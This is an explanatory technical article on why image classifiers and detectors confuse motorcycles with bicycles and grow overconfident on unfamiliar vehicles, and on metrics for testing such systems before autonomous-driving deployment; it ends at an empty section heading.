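Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label, even if it isn't part of the object. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes shortcut learning as the use of easy rules that have no causal connection to the label and fail when the distribution shifts. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) calls the background the best-documented shortcut in natural images, and notes that classifiers can name some ImageNet objects even after researchers have removed them from the picture.

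Suppose 95% of the motorcycles in a training set are on open road and 5% are in cycle lanes, and the reverse is true of bicycles. A cycle lane then favours "bicycle" by 19 to 1. If a distant vehicle's visible parts favour "motorcycle" by 5 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of "motorcycle" in that lane are 5 to 19, a probability of 21%, so the network labels the vehicle "bicycle" even though it looks more like a motorcycle. If a clearly visible engine favoured "motorcycle" by 100 to 1, the probability would be 84% in the same lane. Backgrounds therefore matter most when the distinguishing parts are too small or hidden to outweigh them.

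Using the background this way reduces errors in the training city but causes them in a city where motorcyclists routinely ride in cycle lanes.

Wildlife cameras provided an early test because each one stays in place and its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network to recognise animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on new images from those locations and 41% on images from nine other locations, although the mix of species was similar.

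Cropping the images to the animals reduced the error rates to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Background outside the crop therefore can't explain all of the difference, and the locations also differed in lighting and type of camera. Researchers still use these images to test how well models handle new places, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Texture or shape?

Texture might be another shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks tended to classify the pictures by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

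*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. It points out that the transferred textures still contained pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed shape and texture one at a time instead of making them compete. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up smaller parts as well. In a separate test, they smoothed away fine texture but kept the edges. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 people kept after each change.

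| | Outline broken up, % | Parts broken up, % | Texture smoothed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 |

Breaking up small parts hurt recognition far more than smoothing the texture did, especially for the ResNet-50 with basic training. Modern training removed much of that weakness without changing the network's design. The method can't separate shape and texture perfectly, since shuffling also adds artificial edges, but it is more convincing than the earlier test, which mixed the two.

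If networks recognise objects mainly by small parts, a wheel or a handlebar will count towards both "motorcycle" and "bicycle", which would help explain the confusion. This is an inference, because the experiment used 16 broad categories and didn't examine which parts distinguish similar vehicles.

### Newer models and tests on vehicles

Training on very large datasets hasn't eliminated shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue. In one example, a model misidentifies a person walking with ski poles as skiing. They generated new images containing each of 124 such cues and tested 15 vision-language models on them. The best model, o4-mini, answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would have scored 41%.

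The researchers kept only cues that lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more, so these scores don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. Extra training on images with misleading cues raised one model's accuracy on cues it hadn't been trained on from 35% to 78%. But it also lowered the model's performance on ordinary questions, which suggests that the model had been using shortcuts to get some of them right.

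The models in that study are no longer the newest, but *SPELUNKA* (2026) still lists failure to recognise objects in unusual settings as a fault of vision-language models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of these models' errors to objects and backgrounds that often appear together in training data.

In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) tested how backgrounds affect the detection of road users. They cut vehicles and people out of Cityscapes street scenes and pasted them onto random photographs. Mean average precision fell from 65.4% to 43.1% for a standard detector based on ResNet-50, and from 70.1% to 50.7% for ALDI++, a detector designed to cope with changes of setting.

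These drops are large, but pasting also changes the contrast around an object's edges, so the missing road may not account for all of them. The scores also average over every class and include missed objects, so they don't show whether the new backgrounds led the detectors to confuse motorcycles with bicycles.

Son and colleagues also changed the ResNet-50 detector so that one early step processed objects and background separately. In a test on Cityscapes, this raised the scores of every class except bicycles and motorcycles, whose scores fell. The researchers suggest the detector had formed a new association between the two. Another possible reason is that the new step averaged neighbouring values where the old one kept the largest, which could weaken thin parts such as spokes. The same change improved both classes in a different network, so it isn't clear that separating out the background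 harms detection of two-wheelers in general.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) shows the effect of a shortcut on cars more clearly because the researchers planted the shortcut deliberately. They trained a network to associate a small, meaningless marker with the "automobile" class of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. Adding the marker to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the shortcut. The network with the shortcut recognised only 48.3% of cars, but further training on counterexamples raised this to 80.5%.

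### When different objects have the same features

A network can also confuse two objects because its features leave out what separates them. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues studied this in older detectors that used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG is a hand-designed method that divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction.

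The researchers wrote software that turns these features back into pictures. One detector had confidently reported a car in a patch of sea water. The patch looked nothing like a car in the photograph, but the picture reconstructed from its features looked like one. They concluded that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct such errors, because the patch's features were too similar to those of a real car.

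People then tried the detector's task of finding chairs. Their average precision was 0.96 on the original photographs but 0.63 on pictures reconstructed from HOG features, not far above the detector's 0.51. The reconstructions were therefore missing much of what people need to recognise a chair. In another test, people sorted reconstructions into 20 classes and correctly identified 31% of the bicycles and 22% of the motorbikes, where guessing would give 5%. Some of the detail may have been lost in reconstructing the pictures rather than in computing the HOG features.

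Modern networks learn their features from data and can keep details that HOG discards, so these results don't show that modern networks confuse motorcycles and bicycles for the same reason. But when a modern network does confuse them, the information needed to tell them apart may still be either missing from the image or discarded by the network's features.

For an image x, the lowest possible chance of error is 1 − max P(y|x), where the maximum is over the classes y. Averaging this over all images gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve from the images alone. If a classifier receives only the features φ(x), the same calculation with P(y|φ(x)) gives its limit. That limit can be higher than the Bayes error but never lower, because computing features can't add information about the image.

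Suppose a test set has equal numbers of motorcycles and bicycles, and 80% of the images show enough detail to identify the vehicle with certainty. The other 20% fit both classes equally, so any classifier will get half of them wrong, and the Bayes error is 10%. If the network's features lose that detail in half of the clear images, another 40% of the test set becomes ambiguous, and the lowest error possible with those features rises to 30%. Better features could remove 20 percentage points of that error, but removing the other 10 would take more information, such as a sharper camera, a later frame in which the rider is closer, or a radar measurement of speed.

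Engineers can't calculate the Bayes error for real traffic, but they can show people the same crops that the network receives. If people reliably recognise a motorcycle that the network labels "bicycle", the image contains enough information and the network is failing to use it. If people can't tell either, the image may be ambiguous, though a network can sometimes use patterns that people don't notice.

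## Why are networks confident about vehicles they were never trained on?

A network trained on bicycles, motorcycles and cars learns to separate those three classes. It doesn't need to learn where each class ends, so it can assign high confidence to a vehicle that belongs to none of them.

### Boundaries with nothing behind them

Suppose a classifier separates motorcycles from bicycles by tyre width alone. In its training set, bicycle tyres are 3 to 6 cm wide and motorcycle tyres are 10 to 18 cm wide. After training, its motorcycle logit might exceed its bicycle logit by the tyre width in centimetres minus 8. A 12 cm tyre then gives a difference of 4 and a softmax value of 0.98 for "motorcycle", and a 4 cm tyre gives 0.98 for "bicycle". A tractor tyre 50 cm wide gives a difference of 42 and a value of almost exactly 1 for "motorcycle", so the classifier is most confident about the vehicle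 that least resembles its training data.

The boundary at 8 cm classifies every training example correctly, and the loss function penalises errors only on those examples. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2020) attributes overconfidence to the fact that training fits P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, but does not constrain that estimate where images like x almost never occur in the training data. A model of P(x|y), how common each width is within each class, would show that 50 cm is far outside the range of both classes.

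*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) said that deep networks are designed for a closed set of classes, and found that rejecting predictions with low softmax values helped only somewhat. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still reports that networks confidently classify objects from unknown classes as known ones.

### Far from the training data

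The tyre example has one measurement and a straight-line formula, but many deep networks extrapolate in a similar way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that combine weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

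According to the theorem, for almost any image x, multiplying every pixel value by a large enough number α brings the confidence in some class as close to 1 as one likes. The proof has three steps:

1. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region stays inside it. As α grows, the input αx moves along a straight line, so it can't return to a region it has left. Because the number of regions is finite, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
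2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. If class k has the largest vₖ · x, its lead over another class j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ), which grows without limit as α increases.
3. The softmax value of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead over j)), with the sum taken over all the other classes. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks to zero and the softmax value tends to 1.

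For example, if there are two other classes and the lead over each is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.45 at α = 1, 0.987 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a normally trained network.

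Hein and colleagues checked the result on images of random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median image reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied its pixel values by 8.1. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a factor of 1.5 was enough.

Real pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can produce an image arbitrarily far along such a line. The theorem shows how these networks extrapolate, but it doesn't by itself explain errors on photographs of vehicles. Limiting pixel values doesn't guarantee low confidence, though. When the researchers clipped the scaled noise images back to the valid range, normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on about 99% or more of them.

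A second experiment suggests that networks are overconfident on noise and on unfamiliar photographs for partly different reasons. Hein and colleagues trained another network to classify CIFAR-10 images and to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, including versions altered to raise its confidence the most. The table shows both networks' average confidence, in per cent.

| Test images | Normal training | With noise training |
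|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar classes) | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Random noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 75.7 | 74.4 |

The extra training removed the overconfidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but barely changed it on photographs of other everyday objects. CIFAR-100 includes bicycles and motorcycles, which CIFAR-10 lacks, but the 76.4% is an average over all 100 of its classes.

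### When a new object gets a familiar object's features

Feature collapse is a better explanation for photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) defines this as mapping some out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as in-distribution ones, which leads to overconfident predictions. If a network maps a cargo e-bike and an ordinary bicycle to the same features, it also gives them the same logits and confidence, and no later step can distinguish them.

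Features can lose the difference between motorcycles and bicycles even though training penalises the network for confusing the two. Training has no such penalty for losing differences that never mattered for the training labels. For example, if no vehicle in the training set has a cargo box, a feature that detects cargo boxes can't lower the training loss.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that features that don't help separate the classes can collapse completely, even in networks that also have to reconstruct their input. But it suggests that keeping these features may introduce spurious correlations. Many networks are also designed to shrink their internal representation of the image from one layer to the next, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that this step can merge patterns that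 differ only in fine detail.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with a toy dataset where networks performed equally well even though one had collapsed features. Similarly, testing a network on bicycles, motorcycles and cars can't show whether it would detect a cargo box.

A network avoids collapse if the distance between the features of any two images is at least some fixed fraction of the distance between the images. But it is difficult to choose how to measure the distance between images. Moving a bicycle a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than adding a box to it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for distances that reflect meaning instead, but these are much harder to measure.

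### Missing features rather than new ones

A network that has no features for what is new about an object may still be affected by the absence of familiar ones. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that this is why the largest logit tends to be lower for new classes than for known ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so an object that activates fewer of the expected features gets a lower total.

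In one experiment, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. On average, images from the six known classes activated about 10 features above a chosen threshold, while images from the other four activated about 6.

A second network was trained on eight classes, including bicycles, but not on seven others, including motorbikes, cars and buses. To find out which features responded to an object rather than its background, the researchers blurred only the object. Features that normally raised a class's logit and weakened when the object was blurred explained virtually all the variation in the largest logit across 857 images of the held-out classes. In the image whose largest logit was lowest, weak activation of these features accounted for 6.2 of the roughly 7.5 points by which that logit fell below the average for known images.

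At the other extreme, some held-out images activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known image did. For those images, the largest logit did not indicate that the object was new.

If the hypothesis is right, a familiar object with missing parts should also look unfamiliar. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the known objects. Before blurring, a random known image had a higher maximum logit than a random new one 67% of the time. After blurring, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

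They also predicted that training on more classes would help by producing more informative features. In a test with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the same measure from 76% to 89%. Images of new classes activated fewer features than images of known ones, so the network still seems to have relied on the absence of familiar features.

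The evidence is fairly strong for the networks tested, but the blurring test may have missed features that respond only to an object's outline, because it left the outline intact.

### A cargo e-bike

An invented network with four features, none of them for cargo boxes, shows how the two ideas would apply to cargo e-bikes. Dietterich and Guyer didn't test these vehicles.

| Feature | Weight for bicycle | Weight for motorcycle | Value on ordinary bicycle | Value on cargo e-bike |
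|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and frame | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pedals | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engine | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary bicycle gets logits of 7 for "bicycle" and 4 for "motorcycle". The cargo e-bike has a longer frame and partly hides its front wheel, so its logits are lower, at 5.8 and 2.8. The two logits differ by 3 for both vehicles, so the softmax value for "bicycle" is 0.95 in both cases.

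The only sign of the unfamiliar vehicle is the drop from 7 to 5.8, and an ordinary bicycle partly hidden by a parked car could produce the same feature values. The rider also makes the vehicle look more familiar. Dietterich and Guyer warn that a familiar object can keep the largest logit high and hide an unfamiliar object in the same image.

If the box also hid most of the pedals, lowering their value to 0.1, the bicycle logit would fall to 3.1 and the confidence to 0.57. The network would then appear uncertain, but only because the pedals were mostly hidden.

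### How confident networks are in practice

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on printed characters from another dataset. The classifier used a smooth function in place of ReLU, so overconfidence can also occur in networks the theorem doesn't cover.

Their CIFAR-10 network was right about 95% of the time on its test set. Its confidence averaged 80% on the test images it got wrong, and 72% on photographs of scenes from a different dataset. Confidence still helped separate the two datasets, since a random CIFAR-10 image got a higher confidence than a random scene about 95% of the time. A confidence of 72% is therefore misleading as a probability of being right, but it can still be a sign that an image is unfamiliar if familiar images usually score higher.

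Images of scenes are easy to distinguish from the objects in CIFAR-10. Li and Hoiem studied a harder case, in which the new images belonged to one of the network's classes but to a subgroup missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. This is covariate shift rather than a novel class, because the correct label is still "dog". One of their practical examples is software that recognises construction equipment and is then used on vehicle models released after its training.

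The study trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and compared its results on familiar and unfamiliar subgroups. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Unfamiliar subgroup | Error, familiar, % | Error, unfamiliar, % | Gap, familiar | Gap, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | New breeds | 1.6 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
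| Four animal groups | New kinds of animal | 10.4 | 29.1 | 4.8 | 18.7 |
| Gender from faces | Under 18 or over 59 | 2.8 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 10.9 |

In the animal task, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 70.9%, while average confidence fell only from about 94% to about 90%, assuming nearly all of the calibration gap was overconfidence. In the gender task, predictions with at least 99% confidence were 12 times as likely to be wrong for the unfamiliar ages as for familiar ones.

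The effect was much smaller in a fourth task, where the familiar and unfamiliar images showed the same 20 kinds of object and all came from the photo site Flickr. The calibration gap rose only from 0.5 to 1.0 points. A network's overconfidence seems to depend on how the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones, so none of these figures can replace a test on new vehicles.

New classes that closely resemble known ones are especially hard to detect. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024). They trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on others. When the new species belonged to a genus in the training set, a random image of a known species had a higher maximum logit than a random image of a new one only 68% of the time. More distantly related species were generally easier to detect.

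Plants and fungi were an exception. They were harder to detect than animals other than birds, possibly because plants often appear in the background of bird photographs. Similarly, an ordinary street might make an unfamiliar vehicle look more familiar.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks are small by current standards. A very large collection of images probably includes cargo bikes, so a model pretrained on it may have a feature for the box. Dietterich and Guyer found a benefit from 80 extra classes, which is a reason to expect some improvement even on vehicles that the collection doesn't include.

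It is hard to measure how much pretraining helps a network recognize that a vehicle is unfamiliar. Lang and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may already contain the classes that a test treats as new. The model may then separate them easily from the known classes, and its score will overstate how well it would handle a vehicle that really is new. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch.

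Pretraining doesn't remove the underlying problem. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that methods relying on familiar features consistently miss objects whose new features the pretrained model doesn't capture well. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty.

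### Ambiguity and ignorance

A network's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the network hasn't learned enough about what the image shows (epistemic uncertainty). Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, distinguishes the two by whether more information can reduce them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, so more training data can't reduce it. If a blurred silhouette fits motorcycles and bicycles equally well, the correct probability stays at 0.5 after a million more examples. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For instance, a network could learn what cargo e-bikes look like from a thousand labelled pictures.

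Valdenegro-Toro counts visual similarity between classes as a source of epistemic uncertainty. This is only partly right for motorcycles and bicycles, because some images don't contain the detail that separates them. In the lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, Dietterich (2021) places ambiguous features and inconsistent labels mostly under aleatoric uncertainty, and sparse training data and missing classes under epistemic.

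A single softmax value can't distinguish the two. The table extends the invented example to two more objects.

| Object | Bicycle logit | Motorcycle logit | Softmax value for bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of an ordinary bicycle | 7 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Cargo e-bike | 5.8 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Blurred silhouette of a two-wheeler | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Mobility scooter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A network can give a vehicle a confidence score of 0.95 because it recognises the vehicle or because it has no feature that distinguishes the vehicle from those it was trained on. A score of 0.50 can mean that the image fits both classes well or neither.

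Comparing several networks can help distinguish an ambiguous image from one the networks haven't learned to classify. Suppose ten networks, trained from different random starting points, classify two images. All ten give "bicycle" a score of 0.5 for the first image. For the second, five give it 0.95 and five give it 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both images, but the matching scores for the first indicate that it is ambiguous, while the conflicting scores for the second suggest that the networks haven't learned how to classify it.

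Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, quantifies this. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both images. For the first image, each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. For the second, each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement.

The method fails if all ten networks ignore the same thing. None of them needed a feature for cargo boxes during training, so all ten might give the cargo e-bike 0.95 for "bicycle", and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the label is right. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from estimating uncertainty on top of features that measure familiarity, unless the networks learn different features.

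A car can often resolve an ambiguous silhouette by slowing down and waiting for a closer view. A closer view of a cargo e-bike is sharper, but the network still has no feature for that kind of vehicle, and its confidence in "bicycle" may even rise as the pedals come into view.

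## How can these errors be measured before a system is deployed?

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on rare vehicles, as it did in the MIO-TCD contest. Abrecht and colleagues argue that averages are inadequate for safety, and point out that standard metrics give an object far down the road the same weight as one just in front of the car. Developers can use several more informative measures, but each leaves something out.

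### Recall by distance and lighting

A simple improvement is to calculate recall separately for each class under each set of conditions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 motorcycles, and a detector finds and correctly labels 900 of them, divided as follows:

| | Within 30 metres | Beyond 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 490 of 500 (98%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Night | 36 of 60 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

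Overall recall is 90%, but at night the detector fails to identify 40% of motorcycles within 30 metres, where the car has the least time to react.

The groups get small quickly, though. With 60 nearby motorcycles at night, the true recall for that group could plausibly be from 47% to 71%. If the developer also distinguished five kinds of weather and four viewing directions, there would be 80 groups with about 12 motorcycles each. Developers also have to think of a condition before they can test for it. If a detector struggled with low, closely spaced tail lights, as one theory of the Tesla motorcycle crashes suggests, a table of recall by distance and lighting might not reveal it.

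### Putting a cost on each error

A cost-weighted confusion matrix takes into account how much harm each error does. If N_ij is the number of objects of class i that the system labelled j, and C_ij is the cost of that error, then:

Average cost = Σ (N_ij × C_ij) / Σ N_ij

The sums cover every combination of true class and output, with "missed" as one of the outputs. Correct answers cost nothing.

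Suppose two detectors each fail on 10 of 100 motorcycles. Detector A labels the ten "bicycle", while detector B misses them. Suppose also that mislabeling a motorcycle as a bicycle leads to a crash 1 time in 1,000, missing it leads to a crash 1 time in 50, and all the crashes are equally severe.

| | Correct | Labelled "bicycle" | Missed | Recall | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 |
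| Detector B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 |

Detectors A and B have the same accuracy, but B's errors cause 20 times as many crashes as A's. Even if A labelled all 100 motorcycles "bicycle", it would cause only half as many crashes as B.

Choosing the penalties is the hard part. A mistaken "bicycle" label would need a higher penalty in a car whose software predicts that bicycles will follow their lane, as Uber's did. False alarms need a penalty too, because a car that brakes hard for a motorcycle that isn't there may be hit from behind. The matrix also has only one penalty for each type of error, so labelling a motorcycle "bicycle" gets the same penalty at 10 metres as at 100.

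### Errors that change the planned path

Planning-based metrics use the car's planner to judge how serious an error is, rather than assigning fixed penalties to errors. The developer runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measures how much the plan changes.

Planning KL divergence measures how much a detector's errors change a car's plan. It uses a planner that assigns a probability to each path the car might take. If p is a path's probability given the true objects and q is its probability given the detected ones, the score is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the paths. A score of zero means the errors did not change the planner's probabilities.

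For example, suppose a motorcycle is about to cross in front of the car and the planner considers only two options:

| Planner's input | Probability of braking | Probability of continuing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Motorcycle labelled "bicycle" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Motorcycle missed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |

Distance and direction affect the score automatically, since a motorcycle that is far away or riding off barely affects the plan.

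The metric can miss dangerous errors because the planner itself may be wrong. If the motorcycle setting in Autoware's crosswalk module were off, missing a motorcycle wouldn't change the module's plan, so the error would score zero however much danger the rider was in. The metric also penalises harmless changes, such as giving a parked van slightly more room. It scores each moment separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that a car that misses a rider in one frame may detect them in the next and still stop. Developers can run the whole system in a simulator to see what happens next, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

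### Whether the confidence can be trusted

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. The developer sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The Air Force's missile classifier would have an ECE of about 0.65 (0.90 − 0.25) if all its predictions fell into one bin.

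A low ECE can hide serious overconfidence about one class. Suppose a bin contains 900 "car" predictions that are right 97% of the time and 100 "motorcycle" predictions that are right 75% of the time, all with a confidence of 0.95. Accuracy across the bin is 94.8%, which differs from the confidence by only 0.002, yet the "motorcycle" predictions are wrong five times as often as their confidence implies. Calculating ECE separately for each class reveals this overconfidence.

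A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half the test images show motorcycles and half show bicycles, a network that labels every image "motorcycle" with a confidence of 0.5 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. ECE also excludes missed vehicles, because they have no confidence value. Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration gets worse outside the training distribution, so a low ECE on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the network's confidence will be reliable for cargo e-bikes.

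A risk–coverage curve shows how a system's accuracy changes when it withholds its lowest-confidence predictions. Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, and risk is the share of kept predictions that are wrong. If 80 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, the risk is 8% at full coverage. If the system withholds the 200 predictions with the lowest confidence, and 60 of them are wrong, coverage falls to 80% and risk falls to 20/800, or 2.5%. Repeating this calculation at every confidence threshold produces the curve.

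*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) plots such curves for three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All three were trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mostly from German cities. The researchers chose which pixels to withhold using the Mahalanobis distance, which here measures how far the network's output for a pixel lies from its usual output for the predicted class, allowing for how much that output normally varies.

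Risk here is 1 minus intersection over union (IoU), so it counts both missed and wrongly labelled pixels. The hypothetical safety requirements are a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. The table shows the results for the network that handled unfamiliar datasets best.

| Test images | IoU with no pixels withheld, % | Coverage at 15% risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 81.0 | 98.7 |
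| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 74.7 | 93.5 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 68.8 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5 | 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3 | 0.1 |

The network would have to withhold its predictions for more than 99% of the pixels in the American images to keep risk within 15%. At 50% coverage, its risk was 28.6%. For one of the other networks, risk sometimes rose as the threshold became stricter, which means the method was withholding too many correct predictions.

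These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds for each image, which they say would be infeasible in a moving car. However, the datasets differ in cameras and labelling rules as well as location, so some of the apparent risk may come from inconsistent labels.

The curve has a more basic limitation for driving. The vehicle is still on the road when a system withholds a label, and Henriksson and colleagues stress that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the risk. High coverage can also be misleading. If motorcycles account for 40 of 1,000 predictions, a system could withhold all 40 and still have 96% coverage.

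### Measuring novelty detection

Accuracy can't measure how well a model detects new types of vehicle, so testers usually give each input a familiarity score, such as the model's largest logit, and check whether known types score higher than new ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lang and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 0.68 on closely related bird species, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's had an AUROC of about 0.95 on photographs of scenes, so the result depends heavily on which new inputs the tester chooses.

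AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no car would use. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, uses one. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of vehicles of known types, then measures the share of vehicles of new types it also accepts. If cargo e-bikes are the new type, an FPR95 of 30% means that the system would accept 30 out of 100 as familiar.

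Neither measure accounts for how rare new vehicles are. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 known vehicles and 10 new ones. With an FPR95 of 30%, the system flags 7 of the new vehicles but also 500 of the known ones. Only about 1.4% of its warnings are correct, and a car that slowed down for all of them would be impractical. A developer can require the system to accept 99.9% of known vehicles instead of 95%, but it will then miss more of the new ones.

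### How many encounters are enough?

Even a test with no failures leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. If a system fails in a proportion p of encounters, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

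A test with 300 motorcycle encounters and no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To support "below 1 in 10,000", a developer needs 30,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the developer would then need about 470 encounters to support "below 1%".

The encounters must be independent, but frames from the same video are correlated. A camera that films a rider for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 images of the same machine in the same light. If the detector recognises the rider in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent frames by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between frames in the same video. With 100 videos of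 300 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 111 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.01% to 2.7%.

Even separate videos can be related if they come from the same street or the same rainy afternoon. Another problem, which Abrecht and colleagues call leakage, arises when nearly identical frames end up in both the training and test sets. This may have happened with the drone footage of motorcycles. Cityscapes reduces this risk by putting all the images from a city in the same set. Developers can also leak information by testing many versions of a network on the same images and keeping the one that does best.

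Safety engineers aim for very low failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the accuracy of neural networks with industry targets. For cars, these targets range from roughly one failure in a million hours for the least critical systems that have a target to one in 100 million hours for the most critical. By the 3/n rule, supporting even the easier target would take 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need more than three years, and a major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

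Lohn also calculated that a system classifying ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to average one error in 1,000 hours. This figure overstates the difficulty for a car, because one wrong frame seldom causes a crash. As he acknowledges, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 motorcycle in 100, and their failures are independent, only 1 in 10,000 will be missed by both. But a narrow motorcycle may be hard for both sensors to detect, so their failures probably aren't independent.

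### Track tests with motorcycles

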